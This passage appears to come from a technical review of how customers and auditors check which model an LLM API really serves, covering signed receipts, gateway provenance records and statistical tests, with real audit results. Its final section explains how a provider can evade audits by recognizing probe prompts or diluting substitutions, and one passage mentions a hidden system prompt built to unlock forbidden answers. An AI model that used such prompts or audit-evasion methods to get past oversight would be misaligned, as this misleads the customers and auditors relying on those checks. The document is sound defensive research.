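The customer asks for a receipt in the request and can include a nonce, a random string used once. The signer, normally the provider, hashes the request together with the nonce, hashes the response, and signs a statement containing both hashes. The response hash covers everything except the receipt itself, so it includes the model field. The customer's software then recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received, and checks the signature with the signer's public key. Both sides put the data into a standard form before hashing, so that harmless reformatting does not make the check fail.

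Many APIs send long answers in pieces as the model produces them. For these, AEX links the pieces in a chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain starts from the hash $r$ of the customer's request and the hash $e$ of the request as the provider finally ran it, and each piece $x_i$ extends it:

$$c_0 = H(r \,\|\, e), \qquad c_i = H\big(c_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, x_i)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Altering, dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes every later value of the chain. The last piece includes a signature over the final value, so a stream that breaks off early lacks a valid ending. A replayed receipt from an earlier exchange fails too, provided the customer used a fresh nonce.

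Gateways complicate this because some alter requests for good reasons, such as filling in default settings. In AEX, each trusted gateway signs a receipt stating that a request with one hash became a request with another. These receipts must form an unbroken chain from the customer's request to the one that the provider ran. The answer has a second chain, in which the host signs its original output and each gateway that edits or repackages the output signs for its own change. If a gateway outside the chain changes the requested model from the 70-billion-weight Llama to the 8-billion one, verification fails because the hashes don't match, but it succeeds if a trusted gateway makes the same swap and signs for it. The customer can then see that this gateway changed something and which policy it cited, but the hashes don't reveal what changed.

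AEX lets customers bind the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields, and a customer who leaves out the model field won't detect a change to it. The signing scheme in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) protects software agents from malicious relays by signing the tool calls in a response and the reason it ended. It leaves prose and identity fields unsigned by design, so a relay could replace the model name and the signature would still verify. An auditor has to check what a signature covers before drawing conclusions from it.

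Guan tested AEX on a single computer with a simulated provider. All 100 timed runs verified correctly, and the median time to check a receipt ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, but the tests don't show whether commercial providers would adopt the protocol.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a gateway that uses only routes and fallbacks the customer has authorized in advance. The gateway may switch to a fallback only after a kind of failure that the customer has agreed justifies the switch. It then signs a record of the route, the price, the response and the usage that the provider reported. The gateway's software runs in trusted hardware, which gives the customer some assurance that it followed the rules. But the usage figure comes from the provider, and the gateway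 can certify only that it received that figure.

### Authentic and true

Suppose a host signs the statement "Llama 3.3 70B gave this answer to this request". The signature shows that the statement came from the host, but not which weights the host ran. The signing software receives only a request, a response and a model name. A host that runs the 4-bit copy and signs the full-precision name therefore produces a receipt that passes every check an honest host's receipt would pass.

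A valid signature can name the wrong model even when the host is honest. When Anthropic's router sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, a signing service at the edge of its network would have validly signed those answers as Sonnet 4. Guan lists the exact weights and the absence of hidden prompts among the things AEX does not prove, and notes that a malicious signer defeats the scheme. A signature is evidence of the weights only if the signing key depends on what the machine has loaded, which hardware-signed reports are meant to ensure.

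An authentic receipt can still contain false information, but this matters less when the suspect is a reseller. A shadow API that answers "GPT-5" requests with a 9-billion-weight model cannot forge a receipt signed with OpenAI's key. If OpenAI signed its responses, customers could demand its receipt and reject any answer without one. A reseller that customers trusted to edit answers might still buy the genuine answer, collect the receipt and pass off a cheaper model's text as an edited version. But it would then pay for both answers, which would remove most of the profit.

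Against the host, a receipt is mostly useful as legal evidence. Today, a host can dismiss a customer's saved response as a forgery, but with a signed receipt it can't deny having sold that answer under that model's name. Receipts also protect an honest host from customers who invent bad answers. They strengthen an audit by testing, because the auditor can prove to a court or regulator that the suspicious answers came from that endpoint. Guan suggests combining receipts with tests, which can show that the answers look wrong for the model named in the signed receipt.

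Receipts can also contradict other records. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. If Moonshot's customers had held signed receipts naming Kimi, anyone could have compared them with Anthropic's server logs. If the same text had appeared in both under different model names, that would have been strong evidence that one of the companies had made a false statement, and Moonshot could not have denied issuing the receipts.

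How much a provider can be held to depends on what it signs. A receipt that names `gpt-6-astra` commits OpenAI to that name, and the model's reference page lists neither a number format nor a hash of the weights. A host of an open-weight model could include both in what it signs. The auditor would still have only the host's word for them, but the statement would be specific enough for an inspector with access to the servers to disprove it if it were false.

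## Can tests on the answers detect a different model?

A signed receipt records the answer an endpoint gave and the model name it reported. An auditor without access to the servers has to examine the answers to find out whether that name was right. The tests described here assume the provider makes no effort to pass them. A provider that recognizes test prompts, or swaps models on only a few requests, is much harder to catch.

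### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cai and colleagues' definition of an honest provider can be written directly as a statistical test. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that the endpoint's answers follow the declared model's probabilities for every prompt. The alternative, $H_1$, is that for some prompts they don't.

The auditor sees only answers, not the endpoint's full probabilities. Two samples from the same model will differ by chance, so the auditor needs a measure of difference and a threshold for it. A false alarm happens when the measure crosses the threshold even though $H_0$ is true. The power of a test is the probability of crossing the threshold when $H_1$ is true. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate first, at 5% or 1%, then look for the test with the most power for a given number of requests. Many tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at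 least this large if $H_0$ is true. The auditor flags the endpoint if the p-value falls below the chosen rate.

A test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a substitute, depends on the substitute. A test may detect another developer's model every time and an 8-bit copy of the advertised model almost never. Passing is therefore evidence only against the substitutes that the test would probably have detected.

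When few hosts are dishonest, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can flag more honest hosts than dishonest ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 hosts are dishonest and the test has 80% power, it will flag 40 dishonest hosts and about 48 honest ones.

### Asking, classifying and grading

The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to four open-weight models and to 8-bit copies of them, 500 times each. At best, the replies named the model family and the developer. When asked about the number of weights or the precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and they often refused or made up a figure. Asking for the name doesn't distinguish a 4-bit Llama from the original, because both will answer "Llama". Even the family name is unreliable. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, mentions locally run models that wrongly identified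 themselves as Claude.

A text classifier is a program trained to recognize a model by its style. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues tested whether the same kind of classifier could tell four models from their 8-bit copies. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, and guessing would have scored 50%.

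Benchmarks are better at detecting large swaps. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B differ by 15 points on MMLU, which is easy to detect. But the 70B model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the copy scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%. An auditor who expects a cheaper copy to score lower can be wrong about both the size and the direction of the difference. The provider's temperature setting also affects scores, so if the provider doesn't disclose it, a low score could come from a high temperature rather than a different model.

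An auditor can also check whether an API's output exactly matches the output of a trusted copy of the model. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so two honest copies should in theory produce identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to various API services and compared the output with that of their own local copies. The outputs never matched exactly, so treating a mismatch as proof of substitution would have flagged every service they tested.

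### Comparing two samples of answers

Honest copies of a model don't reproduce each other's text, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares whole samples of answers. The auditor sends a set of prompts, 25 in the main experiments, to both the endpoint and a reference copy, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. If both run the same model, an answer from the endpoint should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other.

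The measure of resemblance is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and the software pads shorter answers. Let $D_P$ be a sample of $N$ answers from the reference copy and $D_Q$ a sample of $N$ answers from the endpoint. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average resemblance within each sample and subtracts twice the average resemblance between them:

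$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Bigg[\sum_{\substack{y,y'\in D_P\\ y\neq y'}} k(y,y') + \sum_{\substack{y,y'\in D_Q\\ y\neq y'}} k(y,y')\Bigg] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{y\in D_P}\sum_{y'\in D_Q} k(y,y').$$

Here $y\neq y'$ means that $y$ and $y'$ are different draws, even if their text is the same. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on", every answer is three tokens long, and the auditor draws three answers from each source:

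| Reference copy | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| a red mat | the old rug |
| a red rug | the old mat |
| a blue mat | the red rug |

The three pairs within the reference sample match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The endpoint's three pairs also match in 2, 2 and 1. The nine pairs across the two samples match in 6 positions altogether, an average of 2/3. The MMD is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2.

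To judge whether 2 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If both sources run the same model, it shouldn't matter which answer came from where, so the auditor pools the six answers, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recomputes the MMD for each split. There are ten splits. The true one gives 2.00, and the next-highest value is 1.44, from the split that puts the three answers ending in "mat" against the three ending in "rug". Only the true split reaches 2.00, so the p-value is one in ten, or 0.10, which is too high to flag the endpoint at the 5% level. Four answers from each source would allow 35 splits and a p-value as low as 0.03. In real audits there are too many splits to list, so auditors use a random sample of them.

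Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models, using substitutes they had made, including 4-bit and 8-bit copies and watermarked versions, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test did worst at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Commercial APIs often return text rather than separate tokens, so a field audit has to compare characters, which makes the test less likely to detect a different model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the declared model, the character version of the test caught a 4-bit copy every time but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught models from other developers every time. Surprisingly, it caught the larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time, less often than the 4-bit copy of the 8B model.

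The field audit, in summer 2024, covered 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. It flagged 11: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale had none. (Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.) Each audit cost less than a dollar. By estimated MMD, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers to the same prompt varied less than the reference copy's. A lower temperature than the auditors requested would also make answers vary less, so the distance doesn't prove that Perplexity ran other weights. The endpoints and most of the models are now obsolete, but the audit remains the best-known demonstration that an outsider can find deviations at commercial hosts.

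### One answer per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is wasteful and looks unlike ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes a test that needs only one API call per prompt but much more computation on the auditor's own machine.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference copy. The reference copy then scores all 101 answers. It ranks each token in an answer among all possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and the answer's score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.27. Less likely tokens raise the score.

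Next comes the endpoint's place among the local answers. If its answer scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank statistic is $r = 0.37$, with ties broken at random. When both sources run the same model, the endpoint's answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over $n$ prompts the auditor sorts the values from lowest to highest, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$. Perfectly even spacing would put the $i$-th value at $u_i = (i-0.5)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared distances from those positions, plus a small constant:

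$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(r_{(i)} - u_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Four evenly spaced values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02, while four values bunched at the top (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) give 0.61. A large result means the endpoint's answers are systematically more or less surprising than the reference copy's.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the Hamming test, giving each 100 API calls. They simulated endpoints that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a different model, and averaged each test's power across that range. A test that can't detect swaps and has a 5% false-alarm rate would score about 0.05.

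| Declared model and substitute | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit copy | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit copy | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit copy | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test is better on 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama, and neither test works well on 8-bit copies. The 8-bit results agree with Gao and colleagues' 7% and with Cai and colleagues' finding that the Hamming test's power against 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 20%. The choice of prompts also matters. The rank test's score for the 4-bit Gemma dropped from 0.392 to 0.136 on coding prompts.

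Both tests react much more strongly to a hidden system prompt. When Zhu and colleagues added one designed to unlock forbidden answers, without changing the weights, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the same scale. The change these tests detect most easily is therefore irrelevant to an auditor who cares only about the weights.

On live services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in more than 96% of trials, and the Hamming test also flagged it at both. On Hugging Face's service, the Hamming test flagged Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The results differed because Hugging Face's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character one position to the left and disrupted the Hamming test's position-by-position comparison. After the researchers put the space back, the Hamming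 test's rate fell to 21%.

### Comparing log-probabilities

An auditor can learn much more from an API that returns log-probabilities. A sampled answer shows only which tokens the model picked, but log-probabilities show how likely they were, so a single reply may reveal a small change in the weights. An auditor with a reference copy of the model can run the same prompt on it and compare the log-probabilities.

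Log-probabilities don't always match exactly, even when the weights are the same. Cai and colleagues ran one model under different serving programs and on two types of NVIDIA GPU, and the log-probabilities of the first 20 tokens differed between setups. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, they still rated log-probabilities the strongest software method, but in the later conference version they conclude that variation in production systems keeps the method from working.

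Many services don't return log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested them from the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, and 164 (23%) returned them. Those endpoints gave log-probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position, a small part of the model's vocabulary.

Averaging over many requests removes only the variation that is random from one request to the next. If the host's GPUs consistently produce slightly different numbers from the auditor's, the averages will differ too, however many requests the auditor sends. This limits comparisons with a reference copy on other hardware, but it hardly matters when the auditor compares an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones.

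### Why honest hosts fail

Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A host processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the GPU does the sums. Requests may also run on different types of GPU or different versions of the software. These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and every later token depends on that choice. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of coming out the same ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$).

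A difference in hardware alone can push a test above its stated false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues ran three models on one type of NVIDIA GPU and tested them against the same models on another. With the false-alarm rate nominally set at 5%, the rank test raised false alarms in 6 to 9% of trials and the Hamming test in 8 to 14%.

Hosts also make choices that change the answers much more than rounding does. They set a default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, add a system prompt, or apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has already used. *API-TAIL* reports that a model developer's own endpoint applied a repetition penalty. Under the strict null hypothesis, that endpoint would count as serving a different model, even though the developer was serving its own.

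An auditor can deal with this by widening the null hypothesis from one honest distribution to a set of them. Gao and colleagues did this in a small way by testing each endpoint against both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, which hosts commonly use, and flagging it only if it differed from both. This rule can't raise the false-alarm rate for either kind of honest host, but it lowers the test's power.

*API-TAIL* goes much further, with a pool of 16 to 19 honest configurations for each experiment. It starts from the surprisal of each token, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed, under the auditor's own copy of the declared model. For each answer it adds up how far the surprisal $s_t$ of each token exceeds the expected value $H_t$, and divides by the standard deviation:

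$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An answer from the declared model should have a $z$ near 0. Before scoring, the method finds the temperature at which the batch's $z$ values add up to about zero. This corrects for most serving choices, which make all answers a little more or less surprising together. The method then counts the answers with $z$ above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under every configuration in the pool, finds the count that each configuration exceeds only 5% of the time, and uses the largest. For batches of 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

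At 26 real endpoints whose hosts offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B without any known special settings, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. Leaving the penalties out of the pool raised the rate at the developer's own Qwen endpoint to 26.9%. The wide pool also makes swaps harder to detect. Calibrated on the same pool, adapted versions of the Hamming test and the rank test never caught an endpoint that served a different model for a tenth of its requests, while *API-TAIL* caught such endpoints at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

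Widening the null hypothesis also means deciding which configurations count as what the customer bought. The pool includes 4-bit weights, so the test passed the 4-bit Qwen endpoints in nearly every trial. That suits an auditor who is looking for another model, but a customer who paid for 16 bits would have wanted those endpoints flagged. The test can also flag configurations that the pool leaves out. The pool includes one default system prompt, but one host openly adds its own prompt to Qwen, and the test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

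### Identifying a model without its weights

The rank test and *API-TAIL* work only if the auditor can run the declared model, which rules out closed-weight models. The Hamming test needs only sampled answers, so it can also compare a reseller with the developer's official endpoint. However, a hidden prompt or a different temperature at either end can make it report a difference. Several 2026 methods look for traits that survive such changes but differ between models.

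*KBF* tests models with questions about moderately obscure facts. All models answer questions about common facts correctly, and none give steady answers about very obscure ones. For some questions in between, a given model keeps returning the same number, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The auditor has the official endpoint propose such questions and answer them under several settings, and keeps those whose answers stay the same. The auditor then checks whether the suspect endpoint repeats those answers, true or not.

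The threshold depends on how often the official endpoint contradicts its own stored answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4.3% of 681 questions. From this, *KBF* estimates the highest plausible true rate, about 6.4% (an upper bound at 99% confidence). It flags a suspect endpoint if its rate is significantly above that bound, which for Opus means above roughly 8%.

Across 16 commercial endpoints, *KBF* detected all 155 substitutions that might have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials that compared an endpoint with itself. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24 and one of GPT-6 Astra about $0.67, not counting the one-time cost of finding the questions. Every substitute was a different model, so the result doesn't apply to a lower-precision copy of the declared model.

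The researchers then wrapped five models in six ordinary deployments, such as a customer-support role or a medical assistant with retrieved documents, and ran rival methods on the same endpoints. One was LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool from the shadow API audit. ZeroPrint measures how much the replies change when the prompt changes slightly. IRIS, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces, has the model generate random values, since each model has its own biases in the values it produces. IRIS first runs a small pilot to predict how many requests the audit will need.

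| Method | False alarms (of 30) | Substitutions caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| *KBF* | 0 | 60 |
| Hamming test | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Hamming test, which assumes that both sides use the same settings. A medical role prompt changes the distribution of answers, so the test correctly rejected its null hypothesis 29 times. But a reseller's customer wants to know whether the model is different, and the test can't distinguish a different model from a different prompt.

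The shadow API audit measured a false-alarm rate of 3% for LLMmap, but *KBF* measured 5 in 16 even without the wrappers. Using the *KBF* rate in the formula that put the share of substituted shadow endpoints at 47% lowers the estimate to about 23%. The two trials covered different endpoints, so neither settles which false-alarm rate is right, and the estimate depends heavily on that rate.

*KBF* also tested 28 endpoints at six relay services and flagged seven, six of them offered as Claude models. At one relay, 47.9% of the answers labeled Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference. At another, the rate was 4.3%, the same as when the official endpoint was compared with itself.

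One-token answers can help identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gave 165 models ten short tasks in four languages and compared how often each model gave each one-token answer. The study used about 326,000 requests and cost under $35. The equal error rate, where false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, was 7.3% with the full set of tasks and 10.6% with about 120 requests. The test is cheap enough to screen many endpoints, but it would wrongly flag about 7% to 11% of those that serve the advertised model, which is too many for it to support an accusation alone.

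The token counts that APIs report for billing provide another clue. A prompt's count depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and models of one family often share a tokenizer. A hidden system prompt adds a fixed number of tokens to every request, so if two models share a tokenizer, their counts should differ by the same amount for every text. Xi used this in August 2026 to test Ox Alpha, a model that an unnamed developer had released on OpenRouter. Ox Alpha's count exceeded that of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by exactly 75 on every usable text. Three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant difference on short prompts, but on longer texts the difference for one of them varied between 69 and 77.

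Three days after Xi's analysis, Ox Alpha's developer announced that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. The token counts had established only the model family, because the older GLM-5.2 showed the same constant difference of 75. Xi inferred the version from other evidence, such as the maximum input length. When an auditor is checking a declared model, a mismatched tokenizer is strong evidence of a swap, provided the gateway passes on the token counts unaltered. A matching tokenizer doesn't rule out another model in the same family or a quantized copy.

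### Detecting a change over time

A test that identifies a model should ignore the host's settings and small updates, and it needs a reference or a list of candidates. Detecting that a model has changed requires only earlier answers from the same endpoint, and the test should react to any difference. It will therefore also react to new hardware, and it can't show whether the endpoint was serving the declared model when the auditor began collecting answers.

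The log-probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues is a method of the second kind. The auditor repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and averages the log-probability of each listed token. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average for token $i$ in the earlier period and $\bar b_i$ in the later one. The test statistic over $m$ tokens is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|,$$

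and a permutation test turns it into a p-value. If "Hello" moves from −0.317 to −0.350 and "Hi" from −1.319 to −1.250, then $S = (0.033 + 0.069)/2 = 0.051$.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a benchmark of 100 algebra questions 0.878 and the Hamming test 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with tracking, $332 with the benchmark and $146 with the Hamming test. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less, was hard for all three methods to detect.

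An API that returns only text can be nearly as revealing if the auditor picks the right prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, which are prompts at which the two likeliest next tokens are almost tied. If the first token leads the second by a gap $\delta$ in log-probability, then at temperature $T$ it wins with probability

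$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

when no other token is in contention. With an exact tie, each token appears half of the time. Now suppose an update shifts the gap by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share moves from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it jumps to 99.995%. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches 0, almost any small change in the weights becomes ever easier to detect at a tie, and ever harder to detect where one token clearly leads.

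The auditor finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties should be very rare, but limited numerical precision and fluctuations on busy servers create enough near-ties that 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a baseline and takes a few more samples later.

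If a token that used to appear half the time no longer appears, the model has probably changed. Three new samples from one prompt aren't enough to be sure, because an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases ($2 \times (1/2)^3$). The method therefore averages over five prompts. In tests on altered models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 for a year of hourly checks, compared with 0.88 at $67 for the Hamming test at its best setting.

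*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends the same prompts to every endpoint, making 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the replies to vectors of numbers and compares the set with a baseline using energy distance, a relative of MMD, and a permutation test that produces a p-value. In trials on the researchers' own server, the monitor detected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next check, and a change of serving software just as quickly. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

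Frequent monitoring needs stricter thresholds than a single audit. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour will raise about 438 false alarms a year. Stability Monitor accumulates evidence since the baseline and reports a change only when the total is large enough. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities in the field, they required $S$ to exceed 1.0 and to be more than 12 standard deviations above its recent average. For border inputs, the shift had to last at least four days.

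Even with that bar, tracking 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. One change, at a host called Chutes, altered only the text of the tokens and not their probabilities, probably because of a fault or fix in the tokenizer. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

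The border-input method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together's public changelog explains one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware provider. In both cases the endpoint's answers changed while its name stayed the same, and only the companies' statements showed whether the model or the hardware had changed.

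## What do such tests prove when the provider wants to pass them?

An auditor who sends an endpoint 200 prompts learns only how it answered those prompts. To conclude anything about the millions of other requests it handles, the auditor has to assume that the provider treats all requests alike. A provider that wants to pass can break that assumption by looking for the auditor's prompts and using the declared model only for those.

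### Why recognition defeats any number of probes

Zhu and colleagues describe a dishonest provider by a substitution policy, which amounts to a function $q(x)$ giving the probability that the provider sends request $x$ to another model. An honest provider has $q(x)=0$ for every request. Suppose a dishonest provider recognizes every probe and sets $q(x)=0$ for probes and $q(x)=1$ for all other requests. The declared model then answers the auditor's probes in both cases, with the same probabilities, so any test will flag both providers equally often. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will catch the dishonest provider 5% of the time. Sending more probes or using a better test won't change this as long as the provider still recognizes every probe.

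If the provider can't tell probes from other requests, they are an ordinary random sample. Suppose it substitutes 5% of requests at random and every substituted answer is recognizable. One probe misses the substitute with probability 0.95, and 60 probes all miss it with probability $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. More generally,

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ probes miss}) = (1 - s\,u\,d)^n,$$

where $s$ is the share of ordinary requests that the provider substitutes, $u$ is the chance that a probe goes unnoticed, and $d$ is the chance that a substituted answer gives itself away. With $s$ at 5% and $d$ at 1, the chance of missing the substitution is:

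| Probes that go unnoticed ($u$) | 60 probes | 600 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 74% | 4.9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

An audit needs about ten times as many probes if the provider recognizes nine in ten of them, and it is worthless if the provider recognizes them all.

The formula also assumes that the provider decides separately for each request. If it instead picks 5% of its customers and always gives them the substitute, an auditor with one account has a 95% chance of never seeing it, however many probes the account sends. Using sixty unrelated accounts with one probe each would bring that chance back to 4.6%. Anthropic has alleged this kind of selection, saying that DeepSeek forwarded the requests of selected users. Routing that keeps a run of requests on the same model reduces detection less. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*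 simulated a gateway that substituted 30% of requests and an auditor who sent 80. Detection fell from 100% with independent routing to 77% when requests stayed together in runs of about 16.

Companies have adapted to known audits before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the ads they turned up. This made the library look clean to the regulators without the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

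### Diluted traffic and near-copies

A provider can also pass without recognizing the test, by answering only some requests with a substitute that is hard to tell from the declared model. Cai and colleagues tested this with two 70-billion-weight Llama models and their 8-bit copies. They mixed answers from the original and the copy in different proportions, and ran the Hamming test on each mixture 100 times at a 5% false-alarm rate. When 8-bit answers made up 20% of the mixture, the test's power was roughly 5%, meaning it flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged the original model alone.

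The measure behind the test explains why the power falls so quickly. If $P$ is the declared model, $R$ the substitute and $s$ the substituted share, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-s)P+sR\big) = s^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R).$$

At a share of 20%, only 4% of the original difference remains, while the random variation between samples is about as large as before. More requests would help, but the number needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the share. The experiment also used 8-bit copies, which the test often fails to detect even when they are undiluted.

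Substitutes from other developers are easier to detect. For typical pairs of commercial models, the random-string method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* needed about 64 requests to detect a substitute answering 5% of requests, and 8 to detect one answering 40%. These figures come from an after-the-fact comparison of samples with and without substitution. With 80 requests, the version meant for real audits detected a 30% share 85% of the time, and it raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases without substitution. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, whose answers were too similar to separate reliably. Many of these pairs were closely related models, which a provider trying to avoid detection would also be likely to choose.

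An auditor needs more probes if honest answers sometimes look untypical. The same researchers compared a 16-bit copy of a very small Qwen model with a 4-bit copy by asking for 16 random bits. Their classifier marked 37% of the 4-bit answers as untypical, and 3% of the answers from a second 16-bit run. If a provider sent 10% of requests to the 4-bit copy, 82 probes would include at least one untypical answer from that copy about 95% of the time. But an honest provider would also return at least one untypical answer in about 92% of such audits. The auditor therefore has to count untypical answers and distinguish a rate of 6.4% from one of 3%. By the standard approximation, that takes about 400 probes for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. The difference was easier to detect in larger models, and at 4 billion weights the classifier marked every 4-bit answer as untypical.

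*AgentProv*, which compares the tools that models choose when offered several equivalent ones, was also less able to detect substitution when only some requests were swapped. It missed a smaller model that replaced GPT-4o on half of the requests, and another that replaced GPT-5.4 on 60% of them. The paper argues that having to serve the genuine model so often limits the benefit of cheating. That limit is loose, because a reseller that swaps 60% of its requests still gets 60% of the savings it would get from swapping them all.

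### Closed-weight models have no reference copy

With a closed-weight model, the auditor's only reference is an endpoint that somebody else runs, which for a reseller is normally the developer's own API. *AgentProv* compared nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with the same models at OpenAI, and all nine matched. The test had distinguished all nine models from one another, so the matches are good evidence that OpenRouter passed the test requests on to the models it named. They don't show what OpenAI itself was serving, because the model names on its API are also only claims.

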